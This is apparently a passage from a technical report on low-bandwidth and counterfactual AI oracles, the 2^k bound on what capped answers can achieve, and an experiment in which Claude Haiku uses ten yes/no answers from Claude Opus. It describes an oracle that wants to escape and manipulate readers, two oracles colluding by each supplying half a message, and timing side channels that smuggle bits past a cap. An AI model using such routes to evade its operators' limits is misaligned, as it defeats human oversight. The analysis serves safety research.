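The name of the catalyst and the password can have the same length and the same score. But the password becomes useless if the owner of the lock changes it, while the catalyst works in any suitable plant and will still work in a hundred years.

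To exclude bits that depend on arbitrary facts, a scorer could redraw those facts at random many times and measure how often the same answer still worked. An old 50-bit password would open a lock with a new random password once in 2^50 times, no more often than a guess, so none of its 50 bits would count. The recipe for the P-256 seed would also fail this test, because an NSA employee who had started the program a second later would have produced a different seed.

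| Answer | Bits in the actual situation | Facts redrawn | Bits that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-bit password | 50 | The password | 0 |
| Recipe for the P-256 seed | 44 | The generator, starting time and group | 0 |
| The P-256 seed itself | 160 | Which usable seed the NSA published | 10 |
| Name of the catalyst, one in 1,000 | 10 | The plant | 10 |
| Protein that binds ATP | 37 | The test tube | 37 |

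The seed falls in between. If the NSA had published a different seed, this one would no longer match the standard, but it would still give a usable curve. The 10 bits that survive this change are the design, and the other 150 identify the seed as the one in the standard.

The weak point of this test is the choice of facts to redraw. In October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, someone put bitcoin on a server with two known flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, and challenged hackers to take it. The winner broke in within a day and published the attack. Most people would call the attack a design, because it is a program that took skill to write. It would presumably still work on a similar server with different passwords, but it depends on mistakes in PHP that already had a fix. The attack keeps its bits if the scorer leaves those mistakes in place, but it loses most of its bits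 and looks more like a key if the scorer treats the mistakes as arbitrary and redraws them.

A count that separated keys from blueprints still wouldn't separate safe answers from dangerous ones. dr s gives the US nuclear codes as an example of a short key with large effects. A launch code contains no design, so it would score zero on that count, the same as a gym locker combination. The password to a server full of weapon plans would also score zero, even though it would give the reader access to the plans. To rate the danger of these answers, the scorer would need to know what each one unlocks, and the answer doesn't contain that information.

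## The low-bandwidth oracle of Armstrong and O'Rorke

A cap on the length of answers avoids this difficulty, because nobody has to judge the content. An oracle that can only choose among 32 permitted answers can't print a 50-bit password or the plans for a generator, whatever it knows. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed an oracle of this kind in 2017 and called it low-bandwidth. (Later papers spell the second name O'Rorke.)

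### An oracle with a reason to escape

Armstrong and O'Rorke deliberately assume the worst case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle gets its highest possible reward for escaping. They also assume that at least one of the texts it could print would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle that maximizes its reward would print that text, whatever the question was.

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed two oracle designs to prevent manipulation. The counterfactual oracle keeps its full range of answers but is rewarded differently. Usually its operators shut it down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally they hide the answer from everyone, and an automatic system compares it with what happens and rewards the oracle accordingly. The oracle can therefore receive a reward only when it has no readers to manipulate.

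The drawback of a counterfactual oracle is that its forecasts describe a world in which nobody read them. In a small experiment, a neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, and publishing a forecast changed the company's profit. A company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 once a forecast of 6 was public. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be without publication, but its errors in predicting profits after publication never went away.

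People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers, but its operators first remove dangerous text from the options it can choose from. In the most extreme version, they ask it one question and let it reply only yes or no. It is hard to see how either word could persuade anyone to release it.

Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles are both meant to prevent manipulation by the answerer, not to stop it from handing over a dangerous design. Wentworth's generator plans would pass as safe because nothing in them persuades anyone to release the oracle, and a counterfactual oracle could print them in full. A low-bandwidth oracle couldn't, but only as a side effect of the limit on the length of its answers.

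Armstrong and O'Rourke credit Roman Yampolskiy with an earlier proposal, from 2012, to confine an AI so that it can affect the world only by answering questions over a single channel. Arbital's oracle, which reports only whether a theorem has a proof, has the narrowest possible channel, at 1 bit per answer.

### The list and the shortest harmful message

The operators write a list, L, of permitted answers and make sure that none could lead to an escape. For questions that need more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest harmful message, and permitting every message shorter than K.

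The length of a message also carries information, so an oracle whose messages must be shorter than K bits can convey almost K bits. Suppose K is 11, so that messages can have up to 10 bits. There are 1,024 messages of exactly 10 bits, 512 of 9 bits, 256 of 8 bits and so on, for a total of 2,047 including the empty message (own arithmetic). This is almost 2^11. Requiring every message to be exactly 10 bits long would cap the information at 10 bits.

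K itself is harder to estimate. The paper gives no method for doing so, and no single value could suit every question. "Yes" is a harmless answer to a question about the weather but might be disastrous in reply to "Should we switch off the monitoring?" A list written for one question handles this better, since people can read each entry with that question in mind. Reading 32 entries is easy, but reading a million at a minute each would take one person nearly two years without sleep. The longer the list, the more its safety depends on an estimate rather than on someone having read it.

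### Rewarding an answer that people will read

The oracle's reward has to be episodic, meaning that it depends only on the current answer and is settled before the next question. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but together let it escape.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the reward with a stock-picking question. L is a list of companies, and the oracle has to name the one whose stock will do best over the next week. Its reward for naming company o is

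R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) ÷ (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies. The paper doesn't define r(o), but it is evidently the company's rank at the end of the week. With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. Then the episode ends.

People read the answer at the start of the week and can buy the stock, so the answer can affect which stock rises most. Suppose company A would rise 4 per cent and company B 3 per cent, and being named by the oracle adds 2 percentage points. If the oracle names A, A rises 6 per cent and comes first. If it names B, B rises 5 per cent and also comes first. The reward is 1 either way, so the oracle can choose between the two for some other reason.

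Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". They add a blank answer to the list to represent the oracle staying silent. A question is top answer preserving if the answer that would earn the most when the oracle stays silent also earns the most when it speaks. The stock question fails because A alone is best under silence, but A and B tie once the oracle speaks. A question about next week's eclipse would pass. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle then decides the outcome instead of predicting it.

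Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the problem is the oracle's choice among self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig sees nothing wrong with an answer that influences events, because people consult an oracle in order to act on what it tells them. In the paper's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. An answer of 0.1 would come true because it would scare them off, and 0.9 would come true because it would encourage them. A third answer, 0.8, is also self-fulfilling but unstable. Her question gives no grounds for choosing among the three, so an oracle that picks one is making a decision about her company.

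Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of values fixed in advance by a rule, which selects the smallest set that stays correct however the reader narrows it down. Under some simplifying assumptions, this set is the range between the founder's chance if the oracle gave no answer and the self-fulfilling value she would reach by asking repeatedly. With both ends rounded to hundredths, there are 5,151 possible ranges, so the answer fits under a cap of 13 bits (own arithmetic). The cap alone would let the oracle choose any of these ranges, but the rule removes that discretion.

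### Which project to fund

For some useful questions, nobody can look up the right answer afterwards. If an oracle recommends one research project from a list and the project does fairly well, nobody knows how the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest also funding a project picked at random from the same list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The judgement of how well each project did can be entirely subjective, because a sufficiently intelligent oracle could predict how its judges would react.

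In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for questions to put to the two kinds of oracle, including $350 for the best question for the low-bandwidth oracle. The announcement, *Contest*, scales up the funding example to a million projects on AI safety. The oracle names team A, the funders draw team B at random, and the oracle gets its reward if A has done better than B after a year.

Picking one project from a million takes about 20 bits, but this reward barely differs among the best projects. If the judges rank projects accurately, the 10,000th best still beats a random one 99 times in 100. An oracle with some other purpose could pick any of the best 10,000 and lose at most 1 per cent of its expected reward, so it could use about 13 of the 20 bits as it likes (own arithmetic). Basing the reward on the size of the difference, as in the 2017 version, would help if the best projects are much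 better than the good ones.

Another idea from the contest was to have the oracle choose among several courses of action. A commenter pointed out that this could be dangerous if a hostile AI were about to arise and one of the courses would stop it. If the hostile AI won, it could set the oracle's reward to the maximum, so the oracle would do best to recommend a different course. The scenario is speculative, but it needs only two options, so a cap could prevent it only by going below 1 bit, which would make the oracle useless.

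Another commenter wondered how hackers get extra bits through a restricted channel. One way is to vary the timing of the reply. If an oracle can delay its yes or no by any whole number of seconds up to about 17 minutes, it has 1,024 possible delays, and anyone who notes the time receives 10 extra bits. An effective cap on the number of bits therefore has to cover everything about the reply that a reader could notice.

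### Two safe answers

The longest message that operators consider safe may be too short to answer their question. Armstrong and O'Rorke imagine operators who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. The operators could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5.

Having two oracles each produce half of an answer is safe if people can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If they can check only the complete answer, the two oracles could collude. Each would supply half of a dangerous message, and both would collect the reward for escaping when somebody read the halves together. Vetting all 32 entries on a list does not vet the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs. The best questions for such oracles therefore break down into small parts that people can verify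 one at a time.

### What a cap guarantees

Armstrong and O'Rourke don't put a number on the protection that a cap gives, but there is one, and it holds for their worst-case oracle:

chance of an event with the oracle's answer ≤ 2^k × chance of the event with a random answer

Here k is the answer cap. A random answer is drawn uniformly from the permitted list and given to the same reader, who believes it came from the oracle. The event can be anything, such as the oracle's release, an explosion or a working engine.

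The proof takes four steps. Let N be the number of permitted answers, which is at most 2^k. Hold the question, the reader and the state of the world fixed. For each answer a, let p(a) be the probability that the event happens if the reader receives a.

1. The oracle has to give one of the N answers, so the chance of the event is at most the largest p(a).
2. None of these chances is negative, so the largest is no greater than the sum of all N.
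3. A random answer produces the event with a chance of that sum divided by N. The sum is therefore N times the chance with a random answer.
4. So the chance with the oracle's answer is at most N times, and hence at most 2^k times, the chance with a random one. This holds for every possible state of the world, so it also holds on average when nobody knows which state is the real one.

The proof doesn't use anything about the oracle's intelligence or motives. A cleverer oracle may come closer to the limit but can't exceed it.

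| Answer cap k | Permitted answers | 1 in 1,000 becomes at most | 1 in a trillion becomes at most | 2^−300 becomes at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 billion | 2^−299 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 31 billion | 2^−295 |
| 10 | 1,024 | certainty | 1 in 977 million | 2^−290 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | certainty | certainty | 2^−250 |

A reader with one try at the three-digit lock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening it with a random combination. A 10-bit answer can make success certain, so the oracle reaches the limit here. A second reader needs something that a random answer would provide with probability 2^−300. Ten bits can raise this to at most 2^−290. Even 50 bits can raise it to at most 2^−250, or about one chance in 10^75, so the reader would still almost certainly fail.

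The second reader is rarer than the table might suggest. Someone who looked for the Jacobian counterexample by typing 67 random symbols would be in roughly that position, and a 10-bit hint would be useless to them. A mathematician who already had Tao's construction would have needed less than 2 bits. The same cap would stop the random searcher but not the mathematician, so we can't call a cap safe without some idea of who is asking.

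The bound also applies to good outcomes. If a cap keeps the probability of a terrible plan at 2^−250, it does the same to an equally improbable plan that would save lives. Operators can't use the number of bits to allow one and block the other.

The operators could use the bound to choose a cap, which may be more practical than guessing K. Suppose a random permitted answer would lead to the oracle's release one time in a billion, and the operators will accept one in a million. They can then let the risk grow by a factor of 1,000, which allows a cap of 9 bits. But they would have to know the one-in-a-billion figure, and nobody could measure it without showing readers billions of random messages.

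### A random answer and no answer

The bound compares the oracle's answer with a random one, while the reader's baseline is the chance of success with no answer at all. A reader who knows the list and makes the best possible use of what they have will do at least as well with no answer as with a random one, because they can draw an entry at random themselves and follow it. Their gain over the baseline is therefore at most k bits.

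Other readers can gain more, as the person with the outdated note about the lock did. A hobbyist may too, if it would never have occurred to them to build a generator. Their baseline is then close to zero, but a plan from an oracle they trust might get them to start building even if it had been picked at random. The cap limits how well the oracle can choose, but not how much people will do because an oracle told them to.

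The bound also does not limit bits of optimization. The one-bit answer "left" added 5.5 bits on average, although it only doubled the reader's chance of getting through the correct door, which is the most the bound allows.

### The same inequality in statistics

Statisticians use the same bound to study how much an analyst can learn from earlier checks on data before later ones stop being trustworthy. Analysts often hold back part of their data to check their conclusions. They learn something about the held-back data from each check, and after many checks their conclusions may fit chance patterns in it.

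*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives one answer that depends only on the length of the earlier results. Suppose the first analysis has at most 2^k possible outputs and that, for any output fixed in advance, randomly drawn data would mislead the second analysis with probability at most β. Then, when the second analysis uses the first one's actual output, the probability of being misled is at most 2^k × β. The proof adds up the probabilities for all the outputs, as above. Replacing the data with the state of the world and the output with the oracle's answer gives the bound on an oracle, except that the paper compares with the worst fixed answer instead of a random one. Comparing with a random answer gives a slightly tighter bound, which follows from the first line of the paper's proof.

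They also define a quantity called max-information, the smallest k for which seeing an output never makes any dataset more than 2^k times as probable as before. Max-information can be large even when the output is short. An alarm that sounds for only one dataset in a million has just two possible outputs, sound and silence, but the sound makes that dataset a million times as probable. In the same way, the single word "false" could give a confident mathematician 3.3 bits about the Jacobian conjecture.

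Such surprises can't happen often, so Dwork and colleagues allow a small probability β that the limit fails. An output with N possible values then has a max-information of at most log2(N/β). For a yes-or-no answer and a β of 1 per cent, the bound is 7.6 bits.

Armstrong and O'Rorke also warn that limiting an oracle's answers to an average of 1 bit protects far less than limiting every answer to 1 bit. An oracle that stays silent 599 times in 600 and prints a complete 300-bit design the other time reveals only about half a bit per answer on average, but it raises the chance of a 2^−300 event to one in 600.

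### Designs in the question or the list

Suppose somebody writes out 1,024 plans for an engine, each a million bits long, and exactly one would work. A 10-bit answer from an oracle is enough to identify it. They finish with a working million-bit design, although the oracle gave them only 10 bits.

The bound holds here, since a random plan from the list would work one time in 1,024. Whoever wrote the list supplied the other 999,990 bits and also raised the odds to one in 1,024, which would be a considerable achievement for a real engine. Armstrong's million projects work in the same way. The oracle returns a number of about 20 bits, which refers to a proposal that may run to fifty pages and a team that knows how to carry it out.

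How much this matters depends on how rare working designs are among the candidates the asker can produce. If one alloy in 1,000 survives 1,200 degrees, a person who knows no metallurgy can write down 1,024 random recipes, with a 64 per cent chance that at least one works. An oracle with a 10-bit cap can then point to one that does. But if one random protein in 10^11 binds ATP, a list of 1,024 random proteins would include a working one about once in 100 million attempts, so the oracle would almost always have nothing to point to (own arithmetic).

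The candidates don't have to be random. A small language model wrote the eight programs in Galanti's experiment, and an oracle that chose among them would have needed only 3 bits, which is under any reasonable cap.

The question can also contain the design. If a user attaches the drawings of an engine and asks whether it will run, the oracle needs only 1 bit to answer. If the chances were even beforehand, a yes doubles them, which is a modest gain for someone who already has one good candidate. The user still ends up with a complete design that the oracle has approved, and counting only the bits of the reply would miss that design.

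A cap prevents an oracle from supplying a dangerous design to a person who has no candidates and no way of producing good ones. It fails when a capable person, or another AI, has already produced a list of good candidates. If an AI wrote the list, the list is itself an AI's answer. A list of 1,024 plans of a million bits each comes to about a billion bits, and a cap that applies only to the last step, choosing from the list, counts none of them.

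The bound also doesn't help when most of the list is dangerous. If every one of 1,024 plans would make a working bomb, even a random entry would be disastrous, and the oracle's skill in choosing hardly matters. So whoever writes the list needs to consider what would happen if a reader acted on a random entry.

### Oracles that return only a probability

Some more recent designs have very short answers, although a cap was not their aim. The best known is Scientist AI, proposed by a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It would model the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes a question and a possible answer and returns only the probability that the answer is right. The paper compares this version to the oracles of Armstrong and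 O'Rorke.

Scientist AI is expected to be safe for a different reason, though. Armstrong and O'Rorke start with an AI that would escape if it could, and restrict what it can print. Scientist AI's training is supposed to keep such a motive from developing. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require that nothing in the training process reward the system for what happens after people use its predictions. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that nothing in training directly favors the rare predictors that do.

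The 2^k bound still applies to a single reply. In the 2026 design, the system returns either a probability written in binary to a fixed number of places, B, or a symbol that means no prediction, so there are at most 2^B + 1 possible replies. With ten places there are 1,025, so no event can be more than 1,025 times as likely as it would be if the reader received one of those replies at random (own inference). The bound would hold even if the training failed and the predictor had a hidden goal, which makes it a useful second safeguard.

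The bound covers only the probability, but the 2026 system can also return an explanation, made up of the intermediate statements it used to reach its estimate. An explanation of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, is 16,000 bits long, so capping the probability at ten bits does little to limit the whole answer. Leaving out the explanation would restore the cap, but people would lose one of their main ways of checking how the system reached its estimate.

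A question put to Scientist AI can also contain a design, as with any low-bandwidth oracle. Scientist AI's intended use as a safety check depends on this. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to install a software patch it has already written, and Scientist AI is meant to forecast the consequences of actions like this. A person with plans for a weapon could ask about them in the same way.

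Bengio's group doesn't deny this. Their 2025 paper lists bioweapons and tailored propaganda among the things a malicious user might design with the system's help. It also describes how someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. As a defence, they propose having another copy of the system estimate the risk of each question and answer, and withholding the answer if the risk is too high. The safety argument in the 2026 paper doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people.

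The paper defines the check precisely. The operators specify a harmful event, and the system estimates how much releasing its prediction would raise the log-odds of that event, compared with giving no prediction. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the prediction. For a rare event, a threshold of 0.69 in natural logarithms would block any reply that at least doubles the chance of harm. This is about as strict as a 1-bit cap, but it applies only to the harm the operators named, so it doesn't restrict useful answers.

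The check's advantage is that it accounts for the effects of the reply, including those of a design contained in the question. However, it relies on the system's own estimate of the harm, while the 2^k bound only requires someone to count the permitted answers. Bengio and colleagues also note that many individually acceptable predictions could add up to a large effect, and that whoever deploys the system has to limit the total separately.

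## Yes-or-no answers in series: spelling out a design and helping a weaker model

A cap on each answer does little if people can keep asking questions. Suppose an oracle can only answer yes or no. Someone could ask whether the first bit of a working engine design is a 1, then ask about the second bit, and so on. After 300 answers, they would have a complete 300-bit design.

### Finding a solution by asking whether one exists

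Computer scientists call this kind of procedure a search-to-decision reduction. The textbook example is satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. The decision problem is whether any such choice exists, which takes 1 bit to answer, and the search problem is to find one. Lecture notes by Hadzilacos (2025), *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, show how to solve the search problem using a black box that answers only the decision problem.

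Take three switches, A, B and C, and the formula "(A or B) and (B or C)". At least one of the first two switches must be on, and at least one of the last two. The reader asks four questions:

1. Can the formula be true at all? Yes.
2. Can it be true with A off? Yes, so the reader leaves A off.
3. Can it be true with A and B both off? No, because "A or B" would fail. B must therefore be on, and the reader doesn't need to ask, because the second answer guaranteed a solution with A off.
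4. Can it be true with A off, B on and C off? Yes.

The solution is off, on, off. With this method, as Hadzilacos puts it, the solution appears "literally bit-by-bit". A formula with 100 switches would take 101 questions, although it has 2^100 possible settings.

Each question has to include the choices already made, because the formula has more than one solution. Suppose the reader asked separately whether the formula can be true with A off, with B off, and with C off. All three answers are yes, but switching everything off makes the formula false. The only solution with B off has both A and C on, so it is a different solution from any with A off or C off. Similarly, someone who asked separately about the piston and the cylinder of an engine could end up with a piston from one working engine and a cylinder from another.

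The same method can find the best solution as well as one that works. The courier with five addresses could find the length of the shortest round trip by asking whether any trip is 16 kilometres or shorter, then 12, then 14, halving the range each time. Further questions would determine the route one address at a time.

Whether yes-or-no answers can spell out a design depends on which questions the oracle accepts. Hadzilacos gives the example of splitting a whole number into two smaller factors. A computer can quickly tell whether such factors exist, but nobody has published a fast way to find them for very large numbers. An oracle that reported only whether they exist would not help find them. If it also reported whether a number has such a factor below a given limit, the reader could find one by repeatedly adjusting the limit.

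### Questions written in advance

Operators might try to stop this by making people submit all their questions at once, so that no question can build on an earlier answer. In *The Query Complexity of Witness Finding*, Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe (2016) worked out how much difference that makes when the solution is n bits long.

If only one n-bit solution exists, the reader can find it with n questions by asking, for each position, whether there is a solution with a 0 there, because the answers must all describe the same solution. If there may be many solutions, n questions are still enough if they all ask about one particular solution, such as the first in alphabetical order.

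Operators could ban that wording and accept only questions of the form "Does anything in this group work?" The reader then has to pick groups of possible solutions at random, in various sizes, and roughly one group in n contains exactly one solution. For each group and each position, they ask whether the group has a solution with a 0 there and whether it has one with a 1 there. If both answers are yes, the group has more than one solution and the reader discards it. This takes about n groups with 2n questions each, or on the order of n² questions in total, and Kawachi and his colleagues proved that no method using such questions can do much better.

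Without randomness, the reader is far worse off. *Finding a Hidden Edge* (Kupfer and Nisan, 2022) describes the problem of finding one working item among m candidates, again by asking about groups. With 1,024 candidates, eleven questions are enough to find the working item or establish that there is none if each question can depend on earlier answers, but a fixed list has to contain 1,024 questions.

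They leave the proof as an exercise, but it is short. Suppose every candidate works, so every group gets a yes, and the reader's rule picks candidate A. If no question was about A alone, the answers would be the same if every candidate except A worked, and the rule would wrongly pick A. So the list must include a question about A alone. Now suppose every candidate except A works. The rule picks some other candidate, B, and the same reasoning requires a question about B alone or about A and B together. Continuing this way, each candidate requires one more question.

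An oracle is also more useful than a laboratory because it can answer questions about groups of candidates. Testing an alloy in a furnace gives a yes or no about that alloy only. Finding the one solution among 2^n by testing complete candidates may take 2^n − 1 tests, whereas a question about a group can rule out half of the possibilities at once. US health officials used group testing in the Second World War when they mixed blood samples and tested the mixture for syphilis, so that one negative result cleared everyone in the group.

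Letting people ask only about complete designs would therefore slow them down much more than making them ask all their questions at once. It would also leave an oracle offering little more than a faster way to test designs.

### How many answers a design takes

Short answers add up, so a cap has to apply to the total number of bits in a series. The 2^k bound then covers the whole series, with k as that total. The table gives totals for yes-or-no answers, taking a megabyte as 8 million bits.

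| Way of asking | 300-bit design | One-megabyte design |
|---|---|---|
| Each question builds on the last | 300 | 8 million |
| All questions fixed in advance, one solution | 300 | 8 million |
| All questions fixed in advance, many solutions, random groups | on the order of 90,000 | on the order of 64 trillion |

At one yes-or-no answer a second, the 300-bit design takes five minutes and the megabyte takes 93 days. If the oracle may give 10 bits per answer, they take 30 and 800,000 answers. A thousand copies of the oracle giving yes-or-no answers in parallel could supply the megabyte in just over two hours, if they all described the same design.

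A reader with a few hundred questions may still be able to get a long design, because the number of answers needed depends on how rare working designs are, not on how long the design is. The protein that binds ATP takes 346 bits to write down, but about one random sequence in 10^11 works. Suppose the reader has a program that can print any entry in a numbered list of 2^40 random sequences, about a trillion. Around 11 of them should bind ATP, and the chance that none do is about one in 60,000. The reader gives the program to the oracle and asks whether the first half of the list contains a sequence that binds. Each answer halves the part of the list left to search, so 40 answers identify a single entry for the program to print, compared with the 346 needed to spell out the sequence (own arithmetic).

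If working versions of a megabyte-long design were as common as the heat-resistant alloys, at one in 1,000, 13 answers would almost always be enough to find one. So a total cap of 300 bits doesn't protect against dangerous designs just because they are all longer than 300 bits. The cap has to be lower than the designs' bits of optimization, measured against the best candidates the reader can generate.

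Operators would also have to decide whose questions to add together. Three hundred people who ask one question each and share the answers can learn as much as one person who asks 300. Resetting the oracle between questions doesn't help, because the readers keep the answers. A total low enough to block short designs would also soon run out in ordinary use. Ten yes-or-no questions a day come to 3,650 bits in a year, enough to spell out the Jacobian counterexample 12 times. Separate totals for separate subjects would last longer, but somebody would have to judge which questions belong together, and the cap was meant to avoid judging content.

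### Ten answers from a larger model

All of this assumes that the reader asks the best possible questions. A 2026 experiment instead used a small language model as the reader, which had to generate its own questions.

The small model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the large one Claude Opus 4.5, both released by Anthropic in late 2025. In a procedure resembling Twenty Questions, Haiku drafts a solution to a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a particular step is correct. Opus answers them, and Haiku uses these 10 bits to revise its solution.

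The experimenters used eight sets of problems. GSM8K contains school word problems, and three sets from the MATH collection cover algebra, geometry and number theory. GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each. The three harder sets are AIME, from an American mathematics competition, MBPP, which asks for short computer programs, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many expert subjects. The main measure was the recovery rate, the share of problems that Haiku went on to solve out of those it had got wrong and Opus had got right.

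With Opus answering, Haiku recovered between 23 and 72 per cent of this gap on the five easier sets and between 7 and 38 per cent on the three harder ones. The 72 per cent figure comes from only 12 problems.

But Haiku also got a chance to reread its work and think again. To separate this effect from that of Opus's answers, the experimenters ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions. In another version, Opus wrote both the questions and the answers.

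| Problems | Number in the gap | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| GPQA | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| AIME | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| MBPP | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
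| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |
| All eight (own arithmetic) | 557 | 19.2% | 21.2% | 25.3% |

Of the 557 problems in the gap, Haiku solved about 107 by answering its own questions and about 118 with answers from Opus, so the 10 bits that Opus sent account for only about 11 of the recovered problems. For the easier sets, the experimenters likewise attributed most of the recovery to asking questions. They found a similar pattern when they replaced Haiku with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

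The last column looks better, especially for programs, but it no longer measures a 10-bit answer. When Haiku writes the questions, only the replies give it new information, whereas a question from Opus can itself be a hint. A programmer who is asked "Have you allowed for an empty list?" has most of what they need before anyone replies. The words of Opus's questions therefore have to count towards the cap, and ten questions contain thousands of bits.

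It's also unclear what Opus knew when it replied. The main text says Opus saw the benchmark's correct answer, but an appendix says it produced the same ten-question results from its own solution. The experimenters revised their paper after submitting it, so the two descriptions may come from different versions. In a separate test, Opus had only its own solution, and a judge could end the questioning after five answers. Average recovery, now including problems Opus had also failed, was 22.0 per cent when Opus answered and 21.9 per cent when Haiku answered its own questions. The judge may have caused part of the drop from the ten-question results, so the test doesn't isolate the value of seeing the correct answer.

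### When a wrong answer comes before a right one

The experimenters published five examples of Haiku correcting itself after ten yes-or-no answers, and said that most of the help came from the "no" answers. In at least two of the five examples, the "no" answers they singled out are false.

One is a shopping problem. Milk and eggs cost $5 together, and three other items cost $10 plus 10 per cent tax, which makes $11. Haiku asked whether $16 was the right total for $5 and $11, and Opus replied no. The experimenters wrote that this exposed an arithmetic error, but the correct answer is $16, which Haiku also gave in the end.

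The other, from AIME, asks how many polynomials x³ + ax² + bx + c take the same value at 2 and at exactly one other whole number, when a, b and c are whole numbers from −20 to 20. Haiku asked whether c could take all 41 values, and whether the answer was the number of suitable pairs of a and b multiplied by 41. Opus answered no to both. Both answers should have been yes, because c adds the same amount to the polynomial everywhere and so can't affect whether two values are equal. There are 18 suitable pairs, so the correct answer is 18 × 41 = 738, which Haiku reached even though Opus had twice told it this method was wrong.

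Haiku might have worked out the truth in spite of the replies, or had better luck on its second attempt. Its results on hard problems vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Without any questions or answers, it retried AIME problems that all three of the Claude models tested had solved, and got 59 per cent of them wrong. It may just as often solve problems it had previously failed. The experimenters don't report how many of those it would have solved on a second try without questions, so even the control may overstate what asking questions achieves.

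### Ten bits sent, a fraction of a bit gained

Reader's gain puts the result on the same scale as the bits sent. For example, a rise in the success rate from 40 to 60 per cent is a gain of log2(60/40), or 0.58 bits. The control is a fairer baseline than Haiku's first draft, since it gives Haiku the same chance to reconsider. The first draft can't be used because the experimenters chose problems where it was wrong, which would make the baseline zero and the gain infinite.

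On geometry, where Opus helped most, the success rate rose from 28.1 to 37.3 per cent, a gain of 0.41 bits. The gain was 0.06 bits on the programming problems and 0.14 bits over all 557 problems (own arithmetic), compared with the 10 bits Opus sent each time.

The experiment couldn't have shown a gain of 10 bits, however good the answers were. A model that already succeeds 28 per cent of the time can gain at most 1.8 bits, because success can't go above 100 per cent. A 10-bit gain needs a baseline below one in 1,000, so these problems were too easy for Haiku to test the 10-bit limit. An average can also hide a few large gains. If ten answers raised the success rate on one problem from almost zero to 100 per cent and didn't affect the others, the average would barely change.

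AIME allows a clearer comparison with the theory. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the same range as the three-digit lock, so ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. Because only one number is correct, the questions can all be written in advance, one for each binary digit of the answer. Opus had solved all 34 problems in the AIME gap, so Haiku could have solved them all with these questions if Opus had answered them correctly. With the questions it actually asked, Haiku solved about two.

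Haiku asked about its own reasoning, as most people presumably would, and its instructions may have encouraged this. But the result shows that a real reader can get far less from the answers than a cap allows. The experimenters also seem to have missed that yes-or-no questions can spell out an answer. They suggest that no series of such questions would help a small model that can't work out the first five decimal places of the square root of 17. Those five digits have 100,000 possible values, so 17 questions would be enough to identify them.

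Asking more questions didn't make up for asking poor ones either. A hundred yes-or-no answers can carry about ten times the bits needed to specify an AIME answer. When the experimenters allowed 100 questions instead of ten, recovery on GSM8K rose from 23.3 to 27.6 per cent, but it fell slightly on MBPP and on Humanity's Last Exam.

The experimenters present the method as a form of compression because a full AIME solution from Opus is about 18,000 bits long and they sent 10 bits. That comparison covers only answer length. AIME had the longest solutions and therefore the highest compression ratio, but Haiku did worse there with Opus's answers than with its own.

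### Hints of different lengths

Other recent experiments gave small models part of a solution instead of answers to their questions. In *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026), three of Meta's Llama models tried 776 problems from GSM8K. Each saw the start of a solution by a much larger Llama model and had to finish the problem. The gains in the last row are this report's own calculations.

| Share of the solution shown | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
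|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 77.5% | 84.8% |
| 10% | 44.2% | 81.1% | 87.8% |
| 50% | 57.7% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| 90% | 76.0% | 94.1% | 95.2% |
| Reader's gain from 90%, in bits | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The smallest model gained the most bits, mainly because it had the most room to improve. Even with 90 per cent of the solution, it did slightly worse than the middle model with no help. The larger models made better use of short hints. The 8-billion-parameter model passed 89 per cent accuracy with 30 per cent of the solution, while the 3-billion-parameter model needed 70 per cent to do the same.

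A short answer helps most when the model receiving it can finish the work but can't start it alone. The largest Llama model had little left to gain, and the smallest often couldn't use the answers.

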